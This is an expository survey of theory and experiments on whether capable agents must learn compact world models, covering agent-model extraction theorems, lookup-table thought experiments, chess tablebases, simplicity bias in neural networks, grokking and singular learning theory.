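A sceptic could object that the either-or goals are hardly different from direct questions about probability. If an agent always knows whether to bet on more or fewer than three successes in ten, its choice in effect reveals whether the probability of success is above or below about 30%. On this view, the theorem assumes most of its conclusion, and ordinary competence at driving or cooking is a different kind of ability.

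Later results weaken the objection by reducing the competence required. For each transition, the original proof already used only about n of the enormous number of possible depth-n goals. Cifuentes shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that each goal can be a choice between just two simple sequences, such as one success or several failures in a row. Suppose an optimal robot prefers to aim for three failed grips in a row rather than one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row. If P is the probability that a grip succeeds, the first choice means that P is at most 0.318 and the second that it is at least 0.276, so two quite natural choices locate P to within about 0.04.

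Nayebi relaxes the requirement in another way by requiring only a low average failure rate, as in the experiment. This limits how often the agent can bet wrongly. If one option has an 80% chance of success and the other 20%, an agent that picks the worse one with probability w loses a fraction 0.75w of the best possible success rate. An average loss of 3% on such bets means it picks the worse option 4% of the time. Mistakes on close bets lower the success rate less, so they can be more frequent, but they barely affect the estimate because close bets occur only near the switching point.

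The average is still taken over bets chosen to reveal the probabilities, so the objection still partly holds. The Manhattan network trained on shortest routes had only received goals that named a single destination. None of these goals tested what it would do after a wrong turn, so its collapse under forced detours doesn't contradict the theorem. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Claim 1 is therefore well supported for agents that can handle multi-step goals involving every part of their environment. An agent with narrower goals needs to know only what those goals depend on, which may be very little.

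### Agents that act at random or can't see the state

Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random, and Cifuentes obtains a weaker guarantee for these agents. Their failure rate δ must be below 0.5. An agent that picks between the two options by coin toss always gets at least half the best possible success rate, so at δ = 0.5 its choices might reveal nothing. The limit on the error is also higher. For P = 0.5 and 25 attempts, it rises from 0.1 to about 0.18 when δ = 0, and from 0.13 to about 0.28 when δ = 0.4. It still shrinks to zero as the depth increases.

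The same guarantee holds when the agent can't see the true state of its environment, even if all the states look identical and it never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After its first choice, the agent can move at random, since it will sooner or later pass through the right state and take the right action by accident. It may even achieve the goal without knowing it. The agent only has to get the initial bet right, and that bet reveals the probability.

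Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. In a world where everything looks the same, an agent could then be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result. Nayebi's theorems for hidden states concern predictions about observations, so their conclusion is weaker. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observable results, so a low failure rate doesn't determine the underlying probabilities. The agent's memory must still distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions. This is probably closer to the situation of most real agents, which can be competent without knowing what produces their observations.

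Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, show how limited the required knowledge can be. Suppose a driver reaches the same corner whether a bridge further on is open or closed, and has to turn left in one case and right in the other. Nothing at the corner shows which case it is, so a driver who does well in both must arrive with different memories. Under their bound, if the driver's overall loss is a tenth of the expected loss from turning the wrong way there, the range of memories in one case can overlap with the range in the other by at most 20%.

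But a single remembered bit, "bridge closed", would satisfy this requirement. With it, the driver knows which way to turn but can't predict where any other road leads. To recover the transition probabilities from memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory is good enough to evaluate a set of extra goals designed to test one-step predictions.

### New goals and new environments

The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns agents that pursue varying goals in a fixed environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had earlier studied agents with a fixed goal in a changing environment. For example, a program might diagnose flu from fever. If everyone starts taking a drug that lowers fever, flu stays as common as before but becomes harder to detect. A program that modeled fever as a cause of flu would predict fewer cases. Either causal direction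 could fit past records of who had fever and who had flu equally well, but only a program that has the direction right will adapt correctly to the change.

Richens and Everitt represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others, together with the probabilities. They consider changes that alter one variable without regard to the others, for instance by fixing its value or shifting it by a constant, and random mixtures of such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred and chooses a decision rule for it. If its expected utility is always within δ of the best rule's, one can reconstruct from its decision rules an approximate causal network of everything that influences the utility. For small δ, the error grows in proportion to δ. If the agent is optimal, the reconstruction is exact in all but a few finely tuned environments.

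The method resembles the search for the switching point in the either-or goals. It mixes two changes in varying proportions to find the mixture at which the agent's preferred decision flips. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains the result by working backwards from the utility. The agent has to know what directly affects its success, then what affects those things, and so on. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose good rules after such changes.

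Their theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a diagnosis, so it excludes driving and most of what people mean by acting. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends it to agents whose actions change their surroundings.

Richens and colleagues observe that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose two features of the environment always change in the same time step, and one causes the other. An agent that knows how likely each combination of their values is after each action can reach every goal as well as possible, even if it doesn't know which feature is the cause. Knowing the cause matters only when something outside the environment's usual workings changes one of the features directly. An agent could therefore have a perfect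 world model by the standard of the 2025 theorem and still respond wrongly to such a change.

### A model that can be extracted may be neither used nor compact

The 2025 theorem shows that anyone who can query the policy can calculate the transition probabilities from it. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the agent may not use those probabilities to plan or for anything else. The calculation would also work on an enormous table that lists the right first action for every goal, much like the taxi driver's memorised routes. The extraction procedure can also recover an agent's mistaken beliefs about its environment, but only if we assume that the agent has such beliefs and acts on them fairly consistently.

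Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning no way to build them without learning a model. They are right about information, because an agent can't meet the theorem's conditions, however it is trained, unless its policy contains enough information to determine the probabilities. But the theorem doesn't show that developers should give their systems an explicit model, or that a trained network will have a part that works like a map. Researchers can only find out whether it has such a part by looking inside the network. The theorem also leaves room for Rodney Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour can do without internal models, at least for agents that react to their surroundings and have few long-range goals.

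The theorem also doesn't support claim 2, that what matters in the environment has to be compressible. Apart from the limit on the number of outcomes, the environment in the experiment had no regularities for an agent to exploit. It had at most 5 × 5 × 20 = 500 transitions with nonzero probability, few enough to list. Such a list counts as a world model under the theorem's definition, and an agent that planned with an accurate one would meet all the conditions. The list becomes impractical only when there are too many states. An environment described by 100 yes-or-no features has 2^100 states, or about 10^30. The theorem still applies because this number is finite, but no agent could store even one probability for each state.

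## Does the model have to be smaller than a lookup table?

An agent can store its world model as a list only if the list fits in its memory. According to claim 2, a bounded agent can therefore hold a model only if what matters in its environment is compressible. The best-known challenge to this claim is Ned Block's thought experiment in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), about a machine that compresses nothing and holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply.

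### A machine that looks up every reply

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block observes that only finitely many different conversations could be typed in an hour. A very large team of programmers could in principle record every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence, and so on. A smaller version stores a tree with one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point, so that conversations with the same beginning share a branch.

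Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Whether the machine could exist matters more for claim 2. Block considers the objection that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences with 10^15 meaningful choices for each, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations. The tree is smaller because only the judge's 50 sentences create branches, but it would still need about 10^750 replies.

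Block answers that his argument concerns the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. He adds that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, which would remove any limit on how much a given space could store. But claim 2 is about agents with limited memory, so a machine that is only logically possible isn't a counterexample to it.

### The table for a one-minute conversation

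Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, estimates how long such a machine could keep talking. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each English word carries about 5 bits of information. If the judge speaks half the words in a one-minute conversation, those 100 words carry 500 bits. The judge could therefore say about 2^500, or 3 × 10^150, different things, and the table needs a reply to each. Shieber cites an estimate from physics that the universe can store at most about 10^120 bits. Even if each reply were only one bit, storing the table would take more than 10^30 universes.

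Errors in these assumptions make little difference, because each extra word from the judge multiplies the size of the table by 32. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, it would still run out of room for the table after about 800 words. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, also considers a store with a radius of one mile that holds a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, which would have room for a table covering 5.6 seconds of speech.

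A machine with a much smaller table might pass a single test by luck, but it wouldn't keep passing. Suppose it can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations. By Shieber's calculation, the chance that it replies sensibly in more than 75 of 100 randomly chosen conversations is about 1 in 500, and the chance that it does so in more than 750 of 1,000 is about 1 in 10^27. A table that covered half of all conversations would still be half the size of the full one.

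Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed adding to the Turing Test a requirement that the machine hold a compressed representation of the subject. If Shieber is right, a test of a few minutes already enforces this, because any machine that passes and fits into the universe must be far smaller than the lookup table. But a smaller machine needn't be intelligent. Block describes a computer that simulates every particle in a person's body. It could converse for a decade with the same apparatus as for an hour, but he doubts that it would be intelligent. Claim 2 is only about size, so it doesn't depend on whether such a machine would be intelligent.

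### The resource argument

The same reasoning applies to agents in general. It has four premises:

1. The agent has limited memory.
2. It has limited experience to learn from.
3. There are many more situations than it could store or experience.
4. The right action varies between these situations, and the agent usually finds it.

The earlier environment with 100 yes-or-no features has roughly 10^30 states. If one of two actions is right in each state, an agent with a terabyte of memory could store the answer for roughly one state in 10^17. If it met a thousand new states every second for a century, it would see an even smaller share of them.

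A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so an agent that reads its policy from a terabyte of memory has at most 2^(8 × 10^12) possible policies. There are about 2^(10^30) ways to assign the right answers to the states, and for almost all of them, none of the agent's possible policies gets more than 50.0000002% of the answers right. An agent that does noticeably better must therefore be in an unusual environment where a policy with a short description works. The agent's program and memory are such a description. If the agent is general enough that one can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from its policy, then the agent and the instructions for the calculation are a short description of those estimates too.

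Limited experience makes the task harder still, because the agent must infer nearly all its answers from a small sample. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that it can succeed only if the environment has regularities that suit its inductive bias. An agent whose designer had installed a good policy would avoid this difficulty, but its memory would still be limited.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. A small world has few enough situations to list. At one byte per move, the 21 million memorised routes through Manhattan take up about 0.67 gigabytes, which fits easily on a phone. But a human driver could not learn them all from experience, because at 20 trips a day, with one new route learned per trip, it would take almost 2,900 years.

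A narrow task makes most differences between situations irrelevant. A house can be in a huge number of states, but a thermostat only has to detect whether the temperature is below the set point. It would work just as well if everything else about the house were incompressible. An agent can also avoid the limit on experience by computing its table instead of learning it, as chess programs do.

### Perfect play from a table

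An endgame tablebase lists the result, with perfect play by both sides, of every chess position with up to a certain number of pieces. A program builds it backwards from checkmate, without playing any games. It first finds all the checkmates, then all the positions from which a player can give checkmate in one move. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every legal move gives the opponent a win. The program repeats these steps until it finds no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. Since captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, it needs the smaller tables first.

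The tables are now very large. *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess website Lichess, puts the number of legal positions at about 4.2 × 10^14 with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight. The seven-piece tables are complete. Lichess has also published eight-piece tables for positions in which a white and a black pawn block each other's way to promotion. These cover only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in real games, and they take up 69 terabytes, or about 1.1 bits per position. Analysts took some thirty years to establish the only drawing move in one game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, which can now be looked up immediately in the table.

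Ronald de Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* in May 2026, estimates that a complete set of eight-piece tables would take 1.5 to 2 petabytes. He has written a program that could in principle generate the set on ordinary hardware. His computer generated one table, for four knights against two rooks, in less than six hours, but he expects the largest tables to take weeks. He thinks the biggest problem is finding someone willing to host the data.

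A short program with the rules of chess and the instructions for working backwards could regenerate the tables, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny for their size. They therefore don't contradict claim 2, which requires only that what matters be compressible. But they do refute the stronger idea that a perfect player must hold its knowledge in the shortest possible form. A player with only the short program might have to repeat much of the computation before it could be sure of a move, while a player with the tables can look the move up. Choosing how to compress the tables involves a similar trade-off. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues found in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* that de Man's widely used Syzygy format was the most compact of those they compared, but also the slowest to consult.

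Most agents can't escape the resource argument this way. Somebody has to know the exact rules before a program can compute the table, much as Block's programmers had to think of every reply. An agent that learns about the physical world from experience starts without such rules. The tables also grow too fast. Chess starts with 32 pieces, and going from seven pieces to eight already multiplies the number of positions by about 90. If adding a ninth and a tenth piece each did the same, ten-piece tables would take 12,000 to 16,000 petabytes.

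### Only some distinctions matter

An agent can also save memory by ignoring whatever makes no difference to its decisions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from rewards, have a criterion for this called value equivalence. A model is value equivalent to the environment if it gives the same expected values, even if it predicts different events. Let π be a policy and v a function that says how good each state is. The model and the environment must agree, for every state s, on

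E[r + v(s′)],

where r is the reward for the action that π chooses in s, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over what might happen. For example, a taxi driver's model might confuse two parallel streets that are equally fast. It would predict the wrong street but the right arrival time.

The two must agree for every policy and every value function in a chosen set. The larger the set, the fewer models qualify. If it includes all policies and all value functions, only a model with accurate transition probabilities qualifies. This fits the earlier finding that agents need accurate models when their goals are varied enough.

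A task-sufficient abstraction groups states so that an agent that knows only the current group can do as well at the task as one that knows the exact state. This is guaranteed if, for every action, all states in a group have the same expected reward and the same probability of leading to each group. A thermostat's abstraction has just two groups, "too cold" and "warm enough".

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) gives the example of a robot with a deck of cards. The robot can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. A complete model would track the order of all the cards. The paper gives the number of orders as 13!, which is correct for 13 cards, but a full deck has 52!, or about 8 × 10^67, and recording one of them takes 226 bits. But the robot can't tell a heart from a diamond or a king from a three, so it loses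 nothing by ignoring those differences.

They suggest that the robot needs only the numbers of red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle. If it has seen 20 red and 10 black, for instance, 6 of the remaining 22 cards are red. With 26 cards of each colour there are 27 × 27 = 729 possible pairs of counts, so 10 bits are enough. But this works only if the robot shuffles before it has gone through the whole deck. Otherwise the same colours come round again in the same order, and the robot can predict them perfectly if it has remembered that order. There are about 5 × 10^14 ways to arrange 26 red and 26 black cards, so remembering the order takes 49 bits, still far fewer than 226.

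How much memory the robot needs depends on its task as well as its eyesight. If it only has to shuffle whenever a red card appears, it needs no memory.

Small models can be hard to understand. Rosas and colleagues show that the most compact models can require "quasi-probabilities", some of which are negative. We can't interpret the states of such a model as situations the agent might be in. If trained systems compress their models in a similar way, a researcher looking inside one might find nothing that resembles the environment it models.

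In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, agents probe their environment to find out which factors affect the task, and their world model keeps only those. They learned from less data and did better on new combinations of skills and objects in simulated control and robotic manipulation. But an abstraction made for one task may leave out what the next task requires, so an agent with more varied tasks has to keep more in its model. Zhu argues that a generalist agent should acquire reusable knowledge of objects and physical dynamics instead of a separate model for every task.

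### Powerful predictors can't be simple

A very general predictor also has a minimum complexity. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read a sequence of bits and guess the next bit. A program learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Legg proves that a program able to learn every sequence up to a certain Kolmogorov complexity must be about that complex itself, even with unlimited time and data.

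The proof uses a construction like Putnam's, in which each bit of a sequence is the opposite of what a predictor p guesses, so that p never learns it. A program for this sequence needs only p and a few fixed instructions, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the complexity of p and c is a constant. If p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, this one must have a complexity greater than n. Therefore

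K(p) > n − c.

Legg also shows that a predictor need not be much more complex than this. It could run all programs of up to n bits in parallel and follow one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some programs get stuck, however, and the predictor can't tell them from programs that are only slow. Building in the number of programs that never get stuck solves this, and takes about n + 2 log₂ n bits. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,020 bits, although there are roughly 2^1001 programs to run. The predictor would be far too slow to use, but its description is much shorter than a list of the sequences it can learn.

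The theorem concerns only what the predictor contains at the start, not what it learns from the data. Legg points out that a simple predictor can learn any repeating string, however complex. For example, it could learn a million random bits repeated forever by storing the first million and checking that they recur. A simple learner can therefore end up with a large model. The theorem is also about the worst case, since the sequence that defeats p is tailored to p. An agent might face a similar sequence when playing against an opponent that has a copy of its program, but there is no reason to expect one from the weather or city streets.

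A capable agent may thus need a model that is large but still far smaller than a table. Recording Manhattan's 9,846 streets as pairs of intersections takes about 30 kilobytes, some 22,000 times less than the memorised routes. The record still contains thousands of separate facts, because no simple formula is likely to produce the actual street layout. A taxi driver in another city could plan routes the same way but would have to learn a new set of streets, and a network of a given size can store only a limited number of such facts.

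## The preference of neural networks for simple functions

A network with more parameters than training examples can often fit the examples with a short rule, but it could also store each one separately or do something in between. Claim 3 is that training tends to find the compressed solution. Some of the best evidence for this comes from untrained networks.

### What an untrained network computes

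Training usually starts from random parameters, and a network already computes some function before it is trained. Mingard and colleagues define the prior over functions, P(f), as the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the function f.

They estimated this prior for yes-or-no functions of seven bits, using 100 million random networks with 10 layers. To identify each network's function, they ran the network on all 128 inputs in order and wrote its answers as a string of 128 bits. For example, "the first bit is a one" gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39, and the sample would be unlikely to include any function twice.

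A few simple functions come up repeatedly. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) finds that the probabilities of functions follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common function is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely, and so on. The most common seven-bit function would then have a probability of about 1%.

To compare probability with complexity, Mingard and colleagues needed a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. They used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files, which counts the new patterns that appear as one reads through a string. A string of 128 zeros contains very few, and a random string contains many. With K(f) as this estimate, the probabilities obey

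P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants that don't depend on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

This is an upper limit, so complex functions must be rare, but a simple function can be rare too. The estimate of K also misses any regularity that doesn't show up as repeated patterns, such as the short program behind a pseudorandom string. Mingard and colleagues report that other complexity measures give similar results.

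Mingard's thesis offers one explanation for the bias, based on a simplified network. The network's possible structures correspond exactly to logical formulas made of ANDs joined by ORs, such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)". A random network is therefore a random formula, and functions with short formulas come up exponentially more often. *Why AI works* (Fink, 2026) derives a similar exponential bias from repeatedly applying logical rules in a fully connected architecture, which suggests that the bias doesn't depend on the details of neural networks.

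### How strong the bias has to be

Simple functions are individually likely, but there are very few of them. By the counting argument, the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−aK), their combined probability is about

2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K).

When a = 1, the two factors cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. When a = ½, the total probability of each level grows with complexity, and a level 100 bits higher is about 10^15 times as likely.

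This makes a large difference to learning. Suppose that P(f) is exactly proportional to 2^(−aK), that the target function has a complexity of 20 bits, and that the most complex functions have a complexity of 128 bits. After 64 training examples, 2^64 functions still fit the data, nearly all of them close to the maximum complexity. With a = 1, the target has a weight of 2^−20 and the complex functions have a combined weight of about 2^64 × 2^−128 = 2^−64, so the target outweighs them by about 18 trillion to one. With a = ½, the target has a weight of 2^−10 and the complex functions have a combined weight of about 2^64 × 2^−64 = 1, so together they outweigh the target by about 1,000 to one, even though the target is still far more likely than any single one of them.

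The same calculation shows why a preference for simplicity doesn't help with complex targets. When a = 1, a target with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of only 2^−100, and the other functions that fit outweigh it by about 69 billion to one.

### Weakening the bias

Earlier researchers had found the bias but couldn't change it much, so the networks' success might have been due to some other property. Mingard and colleagues found a way to change it in networks that use tanh as their activation function, which each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. Tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the initial weights are large, most units sit near one end of this range, and a small change in the input can flip some of them to the other end. The effect grows from layer to layer until similar inputs give unrelated outputs.

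The researchers compared networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 with networks where it was 8. In the first group, the combined probability of the functions at each level of complexity was nearly the same across levels, as expected for a = 1. In the second, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but each had a probability of only about 3 × 10^−14, and complex functions together held most of the probability.

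They then trained both kinds of network from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 inputs until every training answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data would get half the test answers wrong. The networks with the weaker bias made many more errors than the others on simple targets, but both kinds did badly on very complex ones. The networks with the stronger bias typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the others tended to learn more complex ones.

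In another test, with 100 training inputs, the researchers discarded every solution whose complexity exceeded a chosen limit. Raising the limit beyond the complexity of the target made the random learner steadily worse, because it had more wrong functions to choose from. The higher limit made little difference to the networks with the stronger bias, which rarely chose the added functions.

Mingard and colleagues predicted the results from the prior alone, to check whether large initial weights were simply making training go wrong. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples. Multiplying this chance by the function's prior probability predicts how complex the learned functions should be. The predictions captured the main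 trends in the trained networks for both sizes of initial weights, so the prior seems to explain most of the difference.

The same pattern appeared in larger networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Increasing the initial weights or the number of layers, both of which weaken the bias, led to more errors. Corrupting 25% or 50% of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the stronger bias. These problems are too big for the full calculation, so the explanation here rests on their similarity to the seven-bit case.

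Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why large networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others, and their experiments address only the first. They suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which arise during training.

### How closely training follows the prior

The prior describes networks before training, so it matters only if training preserves the bias. In principle, one could learn without gradient descent by repeatedly drawing random parameters and keeping only the networks that get every training example right. The functions these networks compute follow the Bayesian posterior, in which functions that fit the data have the same relative probabilities as in the prior.

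In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared this distribution with the results of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of examples for each step. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same data and counted how often each set of answers to the test questions appeared. Measuring the posterior by random search would have taken far too long, so they estimated it with an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

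The two distributions were strongly correlated for several kinds of networks trained on images, film reviews and radar data. In one experiment with handwritten digits, a single set of answers to 100 test images, with one mistake, accounted for about half the probability in each distribution. The probabilities of the functions that fit the training data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the tiny fraction of them that made up most of the posterior. The researchers concluded that the bias comes mainly from the way parameters map to functions, not from a special property of SGD.

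Later experiments in Mingard's thesis show the limits of this result. A network that processes small photographs in overlapping patches had about the same overall accuracy as its Bayesian counterpart, but often got different images right. The Bayesian version misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, compared with about 5% for the trained network. Mingard attributes the difference to feature learning (training changes which image properties the network detects) and concludes that the prior alone can't explain generalisation.

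Training can also make up for a weak bias toward simple functions. When Mingard trained networks with large initial weights on handwritten digits, the networks got about 10% of the test images wrong, compared with 41% for single functions drawn from the posterior. A majority vote among many functions drawn this way would have done about as well as the trained networks, so training seems to have averaged out much of the noise instead of picking one function at random. Sampling from the posterior therefore approximates training best for very wide networks on fairly easy tasks, where the features change little during training.

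### From a memorised list to a rule

In 2022, Power and colleagues described a network that first memorised its training data and later learned a rule. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In the version described in Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), the network was trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did no better than chance on the others. Training continued, although almost no training error remained. Then, within a few thousand steps, accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden late generalisation grokking.

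Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what the network had learned. The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a 113-hour clock, and adds them by adding their angles. On this clock, 32 is at 102° and 41 is at 131°. The angles add up to 233°, which is the position of 73.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for a few different whole numbers k, where a and b are the numbers to be added. The right answer gets the maximum of 1 for every k. With k = 1 alone, 74 would score 0.998 and be hard to tell apart from 73. With k = 40, it would score −0.61. Adding the scores for several values of k makes the right answer stand out. The circular pattern is absent from the parameters early in training and appears at about the time that generalisation begins.

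Both solutions fit the training data. The network switched because of weight decay, a common training method that pulls all parameters towards zero. Mingard found a similar effect in the simplified networks that correspond to logical formulas. In these networks, functions with shorter formulas need smaller weights, so weight decay in effect penalizes longer formulas.

The experiment supports claim 3, because training replaced a list of thousands of answers with a compact method. But the network learned the list first and took much longer to find the compact method. If the researchers had stopped training as soon as the network got every training example right, as Mingard and colleagues did in their seven-bit experiments, they would have concluded that it memorises. Whether training finds a compact method can therefore depend on how long it runs and on whether it penalises large parameters.

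### Deep learning as a search for programs

Furman argues that grokking is one example of how deep learning works in general. On this hypothesis, deep learning works because it is a practical form of program synthesis, a search for simple programs that explain the data. A program here is a solution built from small steps that each use only a few inputs. Solomonoff's ideal learner also favours short programs, but trying them all would take far too long, so gradient descent would have to build them up gradually.

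Part of the evidence comes from looking inside networks. In the image classifier InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to dogs' heads and gets its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network uses the same edge-detecting units to recognize both wheels and faces, much as a program reuses a subroutine. Furman also points out that networks with different architectures often develop similar internal representations when trained on the same task, as one might expect if they were all finding similar programs.

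The hypothesis distinguishes a function from the program that computes it, which the prior over functions does not. A complete table of all 12,769 sums and the method with the circle are very different programs, but they give the same answers, so they compute the same function, with the same Kolmogorov complexity. Furman therefore separates the parameters, the program they carry out, and the function it computes. Mingard and colleagues showed that networks favour simple functions, but a network could compute a simple function with a long program. Claim 3 needs the program to be compact as well. Good performance on unseen inputs is some evidence that it is, because a table of the training examples alone couldn't achieve it.

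Furman acknowledges that researchers have found very few programs as clear as the one for modular addition, and compares the situation to studying a computer chip by measuring its transistors, which might reveal no sign of the software it is running. Failing to find a program therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, but this also makes the hypothesis harder to test. Furman identifies two further gaps. First, programs are discrete while parameters vary continuously, and there is no agreed definition of when a network has changed from one program to another. Second, nobody knows how gradient descent could find good programs so quickly, given that known approximations to Solomonoff's method take exponential time.

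### Simple for a particular architecture

One objection to the hypothesis is that "simple" means something different for each architecture. In Mingard's simplified networks, a simple function is one with a short formula of ANDs joined by ORs. The parity function of seven bits has a very short program, but a formula of this kind needs 64 clauses to express it, the most that any seven-bit function can require. Changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but this bound doesn't apply to a network of fixed size, because such a network can't run every program.

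Ordinary feedforward networks, in which data pass through each layer once, have particular trouble with repeated procedures. A program can include a step once and run it in a loop, but a feedforward network has separate parameters in each layer, so it may have to learn the step again for every repetition. It also can't repeat the step more often than its depth allows. This may partly explain why networks failed on 48 steps of rule 30.

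Goel, Kakade and colleagues showed in 2022 that a different architecture can avoid this. Their network reuses the same parameters across many layers and positions, so the number of separate parameters stays constant however large the problem is. They proved that it can learn as well as any efficient learning algorithm that a constant-size program can describe. Sharing parameters makes a repeated procedure simple for the network, as it is in an ordinary programming language.

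Singular learning theory offers another way to define simplicity. It studies models in which many different parameter settings give the same function, as they do in neural networks. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how quickly the set of good parameter settings shrinks as the permitted excess error falls. Roughly, halving that error divides the volume of the set by 2^λ. When two solutions fit equally well, a Bayesian learner with plenty of data assigns more probability to the one with the smaller λ, because more of the nearby settings are almost as good.

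Skalse, a co-author of the study of SGD as a Bayesian sampler, objects in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that this doesn't explain why networks generalise. The paper's example is a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials, set up so that an intuitively implausible polynomial has a smaller λ than a plain one. The theory applies to this model as well as to neural networks, yet the model would generalise badly. Generalisation depends on which functions are easy to express with the parameters, and the theory takes that as given.

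In the discussion that followed, a defender of the theory largely agreed, writing that it comes close to explaining how models with too many parameters can generalise, but not why neural networks actually do so on natural data. Skalse in turn expects a small λ to go with simplicity in real networks, but thinks this needs a separate argument. Another participant pointed out that networks sometimes memorise modular addition, which would be hard to explain if SGD were equivalent to Bayesian sampling. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds that the theory's approximations can be very inaccurate for large networks with a realistic amount of data.

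Some researchers are trying to supply the missing connection to short programs. *Proof idea SLT to AIT* sketches an argument that Bayesian learning on recurrent networks, which can repeat steps, is equivalent to a version of Solomonoff induction that limits the programs' length, running time and memory. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a limit on the errors of Bayesian learning on networks that also covers data unlike the training data. But these results are about Bayesian learning, and one commenter on *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* objects that SGD is a completely different algorithm because it improves the network by small local steps. The experiments with SGD suggest that this overstates the difference for wide networks on simple tasks, but the objection may well hold for networks used in practice.

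### Where the bias hurts

A bias towards simplicity helps only if the right answer is simple in the sense that the network favours. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where it isn't. They started from the finding that much of the bias comes from ReLU, a popular activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They then used an automated search to find a new activation function for each task. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on examples held back from training. They measured the trained network's complexity by adding up the rises and falls in its output along straight lines between training examples.

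For image classification, the new functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search began from ReLU, it ended with a function very similar to GeLU, a smooth variant already widely used. Researchers seem to have found nearly the best choice for these tasks by trial and error.

The results were different for regression, where the networks had to treat the same labels as numbers, for instance by outputting 7.0 for a picture of a seven. Accuracy was lower than for classification, although the images were the same, and the new activation functions clearly helped. The more accurate networks also computed more complex functions, a correlation that was absent for classification.

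Neural networks have long done poorly on tables of data, where a small change in one column can make a large difference to the answer. On 16 such datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data with a series of yes-or-no questions. Networks with the new activation functions matched the trees, and sometimes beat them when each column had its own function. But low complexity helped on some of the datasets, and ReLU did quite well on these. The researchers also found that new activation functions could eliminate the delay in generalising on tasks where networks show grokking. They think this supports the idea that grokking results from a mismatch between the data and the architecture.

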